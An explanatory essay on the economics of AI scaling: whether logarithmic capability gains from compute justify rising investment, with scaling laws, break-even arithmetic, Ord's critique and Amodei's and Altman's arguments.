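# Is continued AI scaling worth it if capability grows only with the logarithm of compute?

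## What logarithmic returns are and when they pay

AI scaling means making AI models more capable by using more computation, or compute, to train and run them. Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A language model first uses compute in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next piece of a text. It uses more each time someone runs it, especially when it writes out long reasoning before it answers. The compute used to run a model is called inference compute or test-time compute. Developers have multiplied the compute in their largest training runs every year since 2020. Their costs have multiplied too, and the models have kept improving.

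In February 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the economic case for continued scaling in a short blog post, *Three Observations*. He wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", chiefly training compute, data and inference compute. He also wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, that lower prices lead to much more use, and that the "socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature". From this last claim he concluded that there was "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future".

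If capability grows with the logarithm of compute, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability. Going from 10 units of compute to 100 adds as much as going from 1 to 10, so each equal gain takes ten times as much additional compute as the one before. Altman presents this as good news because the gains are predictable and keep coming, but a sceptic can see the same pattern as a very poor return on compute. The fall in prices is less disputed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a fixed level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year, which is close to Altman's figure.

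### Loss, test scores and the shape of the curve

Talk of "logarithmic returns" tends to run together two different graphs. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, drew the older one. They trained models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and recorded the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower is better. With model size and data chosen well for the budget, loss followed a simple formula:

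*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.050

Here *C* is training compute and *C*₀ is a constant that depends on the text. This is a power law, not a logarithm. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much.

In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord treats the millionfold increase in compute needed to halve a model's loss as evidence of extremely poor scaling. But loss is an awkward unit, because it is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next piece of text. When loss falls from 6 to 3, the range in Ord's example, the typical probability given to the correct text rises from about 0.25% to about 5%, roughly a twentyfold increase.

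The formula also cannot hold for ever. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero, because no model can predict text perfectly. Later versions include a floor for this reason. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) writes the law as a fixed floor plus a part that shrinks with compute, and only the second part can be improved. That part falls faster than Kaplan's exponent suggests. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla estimates to calculate that halving it takes roughly 90 times the compute. Kaplan's exponent implies a factor of about a million. Both are fair estimates of the compute needed to halve the error, and they differ mainly in how much of the loss they count as error.

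The other graph plots a model's test score against the logarithm of compute. In a well-known example that OpenAI published in 2024, the o1 model's accuracy on hard school mathematics rose in a nearly straight line as training compute, or inference compute, increased by constant multiples. Such a line can only be the middle of a longer curve, because a score cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Fogelson and colleagues explain the curve's shape. Suppose an answer takes a few hundred pieces of text and every one must be right. The chance of a correct answer is then the probability of getting each piece right, multiplied by itself a few hundred times. When loss falls as a power of compute, this product forms an S-shaped curve against log compute. Under their formula and the Chinchilla exponent, a model that starts at 10% moves with successive tenfold increases in compute to about 20%, 32%, 45%,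 57%, 68%, 76% and 82%. The rise is nearly straight for the first four or five steps and then flattens.

GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, GPT-3 about 3 × 10²³ and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, so compute grew around seventyfold at each step. By Kaplan's formula, an increase of that size lowers the loss by about a fifth. Over the two steps, the models went from hardly being able to keep to a subject for a page to being able to pass professional examinations.

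### What better algorithms change

Training methods and data have also improved, so developers can reach a given level of capability with less compute. Researchers account for this with effective compute, which is the compute used in a training run multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. If a new method reaches last year's level with a tenth of the compute, the same chips now supply ten times the effective compute.

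*Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, and training costs 3.5 times a year. Costs rise more slowly because each dollar buys better chips. The growth in algorithmic efficiency is much less certain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates about 3.5 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of 6 times a year, but its estimates range from 1 to 50 depending on which family of models is used for calibration. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Multiplied by the fivefold growth in raw compute, that interval implies that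 effective compute grows between 10-fold and 250-fold a year.

More efficient methods need not change the shape of the curve. On a graph of capability against log compute, a more efficient method shifts the whole line to the left. Every level then takes less compute, but the next level still takes the same multiple of the compute needed for the last. Ord emphasizes this point, and the experiments support him for most innovations. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed post-2017 improvements from a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and found that the improvements had saved a roughly constant share of compute at every size tested.

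They also found a large exception. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the design it replaced, grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the switch had changed the slope itself. Together with a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data, the switch accounts for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, counted on a logarithmic scale. That figure is somewhat doubtful, because the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolating to frontier models spans five orders of magnitude. Still, a better slope is possible. Each further gain would then require multiplying compute by a smaller factor.

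### Capability depends on the yardstick

"Intelligence" has no natural unit, which matters to Altman's argument. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use the same coding models. One checks the model's work every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible in that time. Her measure can't exceed 100%, so she will care less and less about the difference between a good model and one trained with a thousand times the compute. The other wants to hand over the longest job the model can finish with tolerable reliability. That measure has no ceiling, so he will keep noticing the difference.

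The second engineer's view rests on how failures compound in a job where every step must succeed. A model that fails at 1% of steps has an even chance of finishing a job of 69 steps. If the failure rate falls to 0.1%, it has the same chance of finishing a job of 693 steps. On a test of single steps, the better model scores less than one percentage point higher, 99.9% instead of 99%, yet it can do jobs ten times as long.

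METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, built a measure on this idea called the 50% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do the task. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present set.

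Ho and colleagues provide figures for comparing the two measures on the same models. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Within families of models that share a training recipe, the score rises linearly with log compute, by about 0.39 points for each tenfold increase, which is roughly the logarithmic relationship Altman described. They also fitted METR's time horizons to the score and found that the horizon grows exponentially with it. Together, the two fits imply that a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the time horizon by about 4, or by 3 to 5.5 using the slopes of individual families. Whitfill and colleagues tested the link between compute and time horizon more directly in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They found that log time horizon rises roughly linearly with log compute across about four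 orders of magnitude, with slight signs of levelling off at the top of that range.

For the same models and the same chips, returns are logarithmic when measured by score and follow a power law when measured by time horizon. Neither measure is the true one. They rank the models in nearly the same order, and the test data can't show which one tracks what people would pay for. Altman's logarithm describes what another unit costs on one scale. That cost can't help anyone decide whether to buy the unit until they know what it is worth, so his argument rests almost entirely on his claim about value.

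### The break-even calculation

The value per step, *b*, is the factor by which a model's economic value rises when its compute rises tenfold. If *b* stays constant, value grows as compute to the power log₁₀ *b*. This exponent is about 0.48 when *b* is 3, 1 when *b* is 10, and about 1.48 when *b* is 30.

Suppose a training run costs $100 million and produces a model worth $1 billion over its life, after subtracting the cost of running it. (Frontier runs already cost more. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that they use about $500 million in compute and projects $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation.) The developer can then increase compute tenfold, and tenfold again, at unchanged chip prices.

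| Cost of run | Value if *b* = 3 | Value if *b* = 10 | Value if *b* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $1 billion | $3 billion | $10 billion | $30 billion |
| $10 billion | $9 billion | $100 billion | $900 billion |

With *b* at 3, the $1 billion run costs an extra $900 million and brings in an extra $2 billion, so it is a good investment. The $10 billion run costs an extra $9 billion but brings in only an extra $6 billion, so the developer should have stopped at $1 billion. With *b* at 10, value grows as fast as cost, and every dollar spent returns ten at any scale. With *b* at 30, the return per dollar triples at each step, so the developer should spend as much as it can raise.

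If the current model is worth *r* times its cost, a tenfold larger run pays for itself when *b*, the factor by which value grows, exceeds 1 + 9/*r*. Value must roughly double if the current ratio is 10 to 1, quadruple if it is 3 to 1, and rise tenfold if it is 1 to 1. The next step can therefore be profitable even when *b* is low, but a profitable step is poor evidence that the one after it will be.

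This also means that scaling can keep paying for several steps even if *b* is well below 10. With *b* at 6 in the same example, four further steps pay, up to a run of $1 trillion, and the fifth does not. By then the world's supply of money and electricity is the limit, so scaling would stop before anyone saw it become unprofitable.

Altman claims more than his conclusion requires when he calls the growth in value "super-exponential". If value grows exponentially with capability, and capability is the log of compute, then *b* is constant. Super-exponential growth means that *b* itself keeps rising, but a constant *b* of 10 or more would be enough to justify rising investment. A rising *b* is no help in the short run if it starts low, since a developer whose *b* climbs from 2 to 3 to 4 may run out of money before *b* reaches 10.

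Time horizon is one way to judge how demanding the threshold is. If a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the horizon by 4, and value were proportional to the horizon, *b* would be 4 and scaling would eventually stop paying. For *b* to reach 10, each doubling of the horizon would have to make a model about three times as valuable. Value could well grow that fast as the horizon lengthens from an hour's work to a week's, but this is less obvious for a jump from one minute to two.

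The table compares training runs at a single date, which understates the case for scaling because developers increase compute over years, as chips get cheaper. At the growth rates Epoch AI reports, a tenfold rise in training compute has come with only about a sixfold rise in cost. To keep up with cost, value therefore has to grow about sixfold rather than tenfold for each tenfold increase in compute.

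### Worth it to whom

The calculation treats "value" as one quantity, yet a developer, its investors and society at large would each fill in a different number.

A developer measures its return by what it can charge, and it can charge a premium only while rivals lack something as good. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that diminishing returns erode such leads. As chips and algorithms improve for everyone, a developer on a fixed budget gets close enough to the leader that the difference hardly matters. Fogelson and colleagues, who include all three, have since narrowed the claim to measures with a ceiling. If customers pay for something without one, such as time horizon, a lead in compute can last. The private *b* therefore depends on which of the two engineers is the typical customer.

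Investors care about the price they paid for their shares. A company can earn ten dollars for every dollar it spends on compute and still disappoint shareholders who bought at a price based on earnings of twenty.

For society the sum includes everything users gain beyond what they pay, less any harm to others. Two experiments by the economist Ali Merali give a rough idea of the gain in ordinary work. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, had 300 professional translators work with models of different sizes. Each tenfold increase in compute raised their speed by 12.3% and their earnings per minute by 16.1%. On a fixed task like this *b* is small and shrinking. Three successive tenfold increases would raise a translator's earnings by a total of about 16%, 35% and 57%, so the total gain roughly doubles at the second step and grows by a smaller factor at the third. Merali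 (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, ran a similar trial with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each year of model progress cut the time they needed by 8%, and greater compute accounted for 56% of the improvement. Neither trial could capture work that earlier models were unable to do at all, and a high *b* would have to come from that kind of work.

Even so, Merali projects from the later trial that continued scaling could raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade. In an economy that produces about $30 trillion a year, that gain would cover the cost of a great many $10 billion training runs, whether or not the companies that paid for them received any of the money. Conversely, if buyers all switch to whichever model is slightly ahead, its developer may earn a great deal from an improvement that leaves customers barely better off than they were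 with the runner-up.

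## The case that the returns are too poor

Toby Ord has made the most detailed case that AI scales badly. In his essay for Forethought, he argues that the scaling laws show "poor but predictable scaling". He starts from a rule of thumb in computer science that a problem is probably intractable, at least by the method in use, if each equal gain takes exponentially more resources. Ord calls this pattern characteristic of brute force, because trying every possible solution one by one also takes exponentially more resources. He agrees that models have improved quickly. But they did so largely because developers quadrupled their computing infrastructure every year, which Ord counts as a cost, even if the logistics were impressive.

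He defines a model's accuracy as one divided by its loss. With the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found, compute then has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists often treat a problem as tractable if the computation it needs grows as some fixed power of the target, but in practice that power is rarely higher than 3.

The 20th power depends heavily on Ord's choice to measure accuracy as one divided by loss. There is no special reason to prefer that unit, and it includes the part of the loss that no model can remove, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate at 1.7. If accuracy is instead one divided by the loss above that floor, compute grows as roughly the 6.5th power of accuracy, which is still steep. The floor could also explain why the Chinchilla curve bends on a graph where a pure power law would be straight, which Ord takes as a sign of even worse scaling. The power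 is much lower when capability is measured by time horizon. In Ho and colleagues' fits, ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by 3 to 5.5, so compute grows only as the horizon to the power of 1.4 to 2.1, which is tractable by Ord's own standard.

Ord concedes the point that matters most for Altman's argument, that financial returns might rise very quickly with technical quality and so could scale well with compute even though the technical measures don't. At the high end, he imagines systems that could replace more than half of all human labour, which would justify enormous costs if a developer built them before running out of money.

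Ord is less impressed by the evidence so far. OpenAI has published charts in which its compute and revenue both triple each year. If the compute caused the revenue, the value per step would be almost exactly 10. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord calls the match suspiciously neat for a relationship that depends on competition, pricing and the supply of new customers. He thinks it more likely that growing revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford. He also doubts that ten times the compute in any one of those years would have brought in ten times the revenue.

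### What the reasoning charts leave out

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord explains that the o1 charts, which OpenAI used to launch its reasoning models, show diminishing returns even though they look like steady progress. Their horizontal axis, compute, is logarithmic, so a straight line means that each further gain takes a larger increase in compute. Most readers know logarithmic scales from graphs of Moore's law, where the vertical axis is logarithmic and a straight line means exponential growth. OpenAI also left the numbers off the compute axis.

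Plain repetition can produce the same line. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues ran models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best answer. Success rates typically climbed from about 20% to 80% in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the number of attempts. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, describes a similar result. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 candidate programs for each puzzle, checked them automatically and scored 43%. Ord guesses that o1 does better than this sort of search, but OpenAI's charts can't show it. Better evidence would be a steeper line, or one that levels off at a higher score. He gives the example of alpha-beta pruning, a shortcut in game-playing programs that halves the exponent in the amount of computation needed to search ahead.

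The next model, o3, came three months later and scored much higher on ARC-AGI-1, though nobody had run o1 and o3 at the same cost, and OpenAI had tuned o3 for the puzzles. o1 had reached 32%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports 75.7% for o3, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize said brute force alone could not explain the scores. Ord put the price of the higher score at about $3,000 a task, for work an untrained person would do for $3. If prices fell at the usual rate, he expected the gap to close in about five years, and guessed it would take less than six.

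In April 2025 ARC Prize raised its estimate for o3's cheaper setting from $20 to $200 a task, and Ord (2025) inferred about $30,000 for the expensive one. A later estimate was $4,500. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored about 90% at roughly $12 a task, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*. Even from the $4,500 figure, that is a fall of more than 300-fold in a year. Ord was therefore far too pessimistic about this benchmark, although costs elsewhere have probably fallen less, since some of the drop may come from developers working towards a famous test.

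### Reinforcement learning and the cost of agents

Reasoning models use extra compute in two ways. During reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. The trained model can then write much longer reasoning whenever someone uses it. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI suggested that RL training and longer reasoning each account for about half the benefit, while Ord attributes most of it to the longer reasoning. The split matters because a developer pays for training once but for long reasoning with every answer.

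Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (late 2025) compared the two panels of the o1 chart. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is half as steep, so raising the score from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the RL compute. A training curve for o3 fits this fairly well, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

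He then estimates how much RL compute would have to grow to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times the pretraining compute. Earlier studies suggest that getting the same benefit from inference takes roughly 1,000 times the compute. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, so it would take about a million times the RL compute.

Scaling up RL was cheap at first because it used so little compute. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in RL compute raises the total training cost from 1.01 times the cost of pretraining to 1.1 times. xAI's launch chart suggested that Grok 4 already used as much compute for RL as for pretraining in July 2025. From that point, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. A further millionfold increase would mean replacing every chip in xAI's data centre with five new data centres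 of the same size.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) challenges the 10,000-fold figure because it rests on slopes read from a few points, and RL methods differ widely in efficiency. In one set of smaller experiments, a better method had more than twice the slope of a common alternative. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute carefully while it was such a small part of the total cost. These are good reasons to doubt the exact number, but they do less to answer Ord's point that RL compute can no longer grow a thousandfold without noticeably raising the total cost.

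Epoch AI also doubts that expensive reasoning will stay expensive. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens (pieces of text) to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell roughly threefold in eight months. Epoch AI's rough estimate of the general trend matches the yearly fall in cost reported in *The Price of Progress*, though small models trained to imitate large ones may do better on benchmarks than in actual use.

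Ord's remaining evidence concerns agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, he uses a METR chart of time horizon against spending to calculate hourly costs, dividing the cost of a task at a model's time horizon by the hours a person would need for it. At their most economical, models cost between 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Near their limits, they cost far more. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. If that continues, METR's trend will show what agents can do on a very large budget, and ordinary customers will have to wait for prices to fall.

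Ord first called this "moderate evidence", then described it as "weak evidence of a noisy trend" in the thread with Tremlett. METR had only estimated the prices of the OpenAI models, using those of the expensive o1. Ord's method also inflates the hourly cost, because it divides the whole spending limit by two hours. That limit has to cover much longer tasks too, since a model's two-hour horizon depends partly on its successes at them.

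METR's records of individual runs give much lower figures. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29. Recent models complete tasks near their time horizon for around 3% of what a person would cost, and this share has not risen between generations. Successful runs are likely to be cheaper, so 3% is probably too low as an average for all work. But even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the time horizon has doubled about every three months. On this evidence, rising hourly costs do not explain the growth in time horizons.

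### The reported wall

In November 2024 The Information and Bloomberg reported that new large models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had improved less than their developers had hoped. Ord writes in *The Scaling Series* that, according to unnamed employees, training well beyond the size of GPT-4 had brought gains too modest to justify the cost. He suggests a shortage of high-quality text as one possible reason. The scaling laws could still hold, but a developer needs more good data as well as more chips to follow them. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, and then "quietly retired" it, according to Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

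Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, gave the same reason in public. He told the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that pretraining as we know it would "unquestionably end", because compute keeps growing but there is only one internet. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an "age of research", this time with big computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform AI by itself, but his view leaves room for plenty of progress from research.

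The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that scaling laws are only patterns in past results and could break at any time, and that a model can get better at predicting text without becoming reliable in its reasoning or its facts. He wants systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. Marcus took the reports of late 2024 as confirmation, and after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 he again argued that scale would not cure these faults.

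Results since then rule out a general halt. Humanity's Last Exam is a test of difficult questions from many academic fields. Phan and colleagues introduced it in a 2025 paper of the same name and reported a best score of 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

The exam can't show how much progress each unit of compute produced. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, it rose about twentyfold over those 22 months. Algorithms, training data and the amount of reasoning per question also changed, and the later model had tools. A score can climb this fast on a logarithmic curve if the inputs multiply fast enough, so the result is compatible with Ord's view of the costs. To test that view, someone would have to run old and new models at a range of matched budgets.

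Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that improvements came increasingly from techniques applied after the initial training, though larger initial training runs still helped. This fits Sutskever's account better than the idea that scaling has hit a wall. Ord's forecast is also fairly mild. He expects scaling to drive AI progress about half as strongly as it has so far, with appreciable slowing in 2027 or later, so the gains of 2026 are not evidence against his forecast.

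### Ceilings and convergence

*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) fits a curve relating compute to scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Shukla's main result is that each tenfold increase in compute now adds only one or two percentage points. But the curve gives a wider range, from about 12 points per tenfold increase at 10²⁵ FLOP to 3 at 10²⁶ and less than 1 beyond 10²⁷.

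The fit is weak evidence. Shukla anchors the curve on only two models, one of them a Claude model whose training compute Anthropic has not published. He also uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in the Chinchilla formula 0.34 is the exponent for model size. The exponent for compute is about 0.155, and using it would probably make the curve flatten more slowly.

A more basic objection is that MMLU-Pro has a maximum score, and Shukla's curve is built to level off near 95%. A rise from 90% to 95% halves the errors and so roughly doubles the number of questions a model can expect to get right in a row, even though the score rises by only five points.

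*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* also estimates how quickly a big spender's lead erodes. Gundlach and colleagues compare a leading developer, whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000 on a training run. Better chips and algorithms multiply the effective compute of both by about four each year. The gap in loss between their models grows for a little over three years, then shrinks, and by year ten it is less than half its peak. With Kaplan's lower scaling exponent, the gap peaks only after about ten years.

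Gundlach and colleagues' evidence is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, models within a fixed price range have been catching up with the best models, but for models with a fixed number of parameters, the gap looks constant or growing. Their argument also assumes that every developer is training its model to predict the same body of human text, and they are unsure whether it holds for models that learn through RL or from data they generate themselves. The argument may also fail in competition, where a tiny advantage can decide who wins.

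Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer a rough check. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, and that the best American one was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer lag in cybersecurity.

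*Meek Models* predicts a different kind of convergence from the one these short lags suggest. In its calculation, the gap in loss closes, but a developer on a fixed budget still falls nearly half a year further behind every year. Developers who stay within a few months of the frontier have probably been increasing their own compute or learning from the leaders' models. Such short lags may worry the leaders' investors just as much as the convergence in *Meek Models*, because the leaders have only a few months to charge for an advantage that cost billions.

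Laws that regulate models by training compute face a related problem. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶. These totals leave out the compute used to run a model, so a model below the threshold may match one above it by reasoning for longer. Better algorithms also make a fixed threshold less reliable. If efficiency improves 3.5-fold a year, a capability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP takes less than 10²⁵ two years later. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defend the thresholds as a first filter. Developers can estimate training compute before a run begins, and regulators can use it to decide which models deserve closer testing. Under the EU's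 law, the European Commission can add a model below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk.

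## The case that each step is worth more than the last

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agrees that capability grows with the logarithm of compute but still expects developers to keep spending more. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, he wrote that a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Another factor of ten, he wrote, may be the difference between an undergraduate's skill and a PhD's. When a new method halves the cost of reaching a given level, companies spend the saving on a smarter model because they value the extra intelligence highly.

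Amodei chose the percentages only to explain the idea. If the trend continued, a $10 billion model would solve every task, and a larger one could earn more only from work outside the list. Companies reinvest their savings based on what they expect the next model to be worth, which is weaker evidence of its value than what customers pay for it.

In a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic didn't buy far more compute. Amodei answered that logarithmic returns lead a company to split its compute between training and serving customers. In his simplified example, a company pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half for each purpose. The serving half brings in $150 billion, for a profit of $50 billion. Moving $20 billion of compute from serving to training would give up $60 billion of revenue and multiply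 training compute by only 1.4, about 15% of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale.

The best split of compute between training and serving depends on how much each step is worth. Suppose that ten times the training compute makes each unit of serving compute *b* times as valuable. With total compute fixed, revenue is highest when training takes a share of log₁₀ *b* / (1 + log₁₀ *b*), which is 38% if *b* is 4, 50% if *b* is 10 and 60% if *b* is 30. Amodei's even split is therefore best if *b* is 10, but he called the 50% a stylised figure, so it is weak evidence for the true value of *b*.

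Amodei also explained how a company can lose money while each of its models makes money. In his example, a model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion the next year and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. Meanwhile, the company spends $10 billion training the successor. By the break-even rule, the larger run is worth it if the successor earns more than $12 billion after running costs, four times what the first model earned. Amodei doesn't expect spending to keep rising like this forever. Compute is growing about threefold a year, while he thinks AI might raise economic growth to 10–20% a year, so the size of the economy must eventually cap the spending. In the shorter term, he fears that a company could go bankrupt if it buys compute for demand that comes a year late.

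Amodei also wants the law to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposes legislation that includes a speed limit on this process, though Amodei still opposes a pause. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait. These positions are consistent with each step being worth more than the last, because a model can be worth a great deal to its developer and still be dangerous enough to others that it should come later.

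### How earlier forecasts turned out

Soon after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen gave an early reason to expect each step to be worth more than the last, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. A model first lowers its loss by learning spelling, grammar and common facts. After that, most of its remaining errors are in passages that a reader can predict only by following the reasoning. The last small cuts in loss could therefore bring the largest gains in ability.

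Gwern also estimated, in an extrapolation he called irresponsible, that predicting text as well as a person would take about 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. He said developers might reach that in 2027 if compute kept growing as fast as it had in the 2010s, but it has grown more slowly. At Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold a year, the largest training runs have grown about 16,000-fold since 2020. Yet models already do professional work in many fields with less than a hundredth of the compute in Gwern's estimate, partly because of better algorithms and reinforcement learning. His general forecast that scaling would keep producing new abilities has been much more accurate than this extrapolation.

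Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave this argument a timeline in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He added up orders of magnitude of effective compute, a method he called "counting the OOMs". He expected about half an order of magnitude a year from more compute and another half from better algorithms, with further gains from letting models use tools and reason at length. He compared the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to that from a preschooler to a clever high-school student, and wrote that a similar jump by the end of 2027 could plausibly produce a model able to do an AI researcher's job.

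So far he has been right about the inputs. Fivefold annual growth in compute and 3.5-fold annual growth in efficiency multiply to about five orders of magnitude in four years, which was his best guess. His prediction of what the models could do is still in doubt, with a year to go. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Comparisons with school pupils also describe what a model can do but leave out the price. Altman's claim that value grows super-exponentially needs some reason why customers would pay disproportionately more for greater capability.

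### Longer tasks

One possible reason is that small gains in reliability add up over a long job, so a model that fails a tenth as often at each step can finish jobs about ten times as long. Toby Ord applied the same logic to time in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time, its success rate halves each time the task grows by a fixed length, which is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success, for example from 50% to 25%.

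Ord's model also implies that agents are highly reliable only on much shorter tasks. An agent reaches 80% success only on tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon, and 99% only on tasks about a seventieth as long. With a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it would be 99% reliable on tasks of about 35 minutes. The model fit METR's early data fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour, from which the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and the measured figure was about 15.

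Real errors are not independent, however. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues gave models a complete plan and all the facts they needed, so the models only had to look up numbers and keep a running total. Larger models completed many more steps, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single step. But models also became more likely to err after seeing their own earlier mistakes. Reasoning before each answer fixed this, but greater size did not. With reasoning, GPT-5 completed more than 1,000 steps, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Agents in ordinary work can also notice and fix mistakes, which lets them finish longer jobs than the simple formula predicts.

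METR found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too conservative. METR published new results in November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year.

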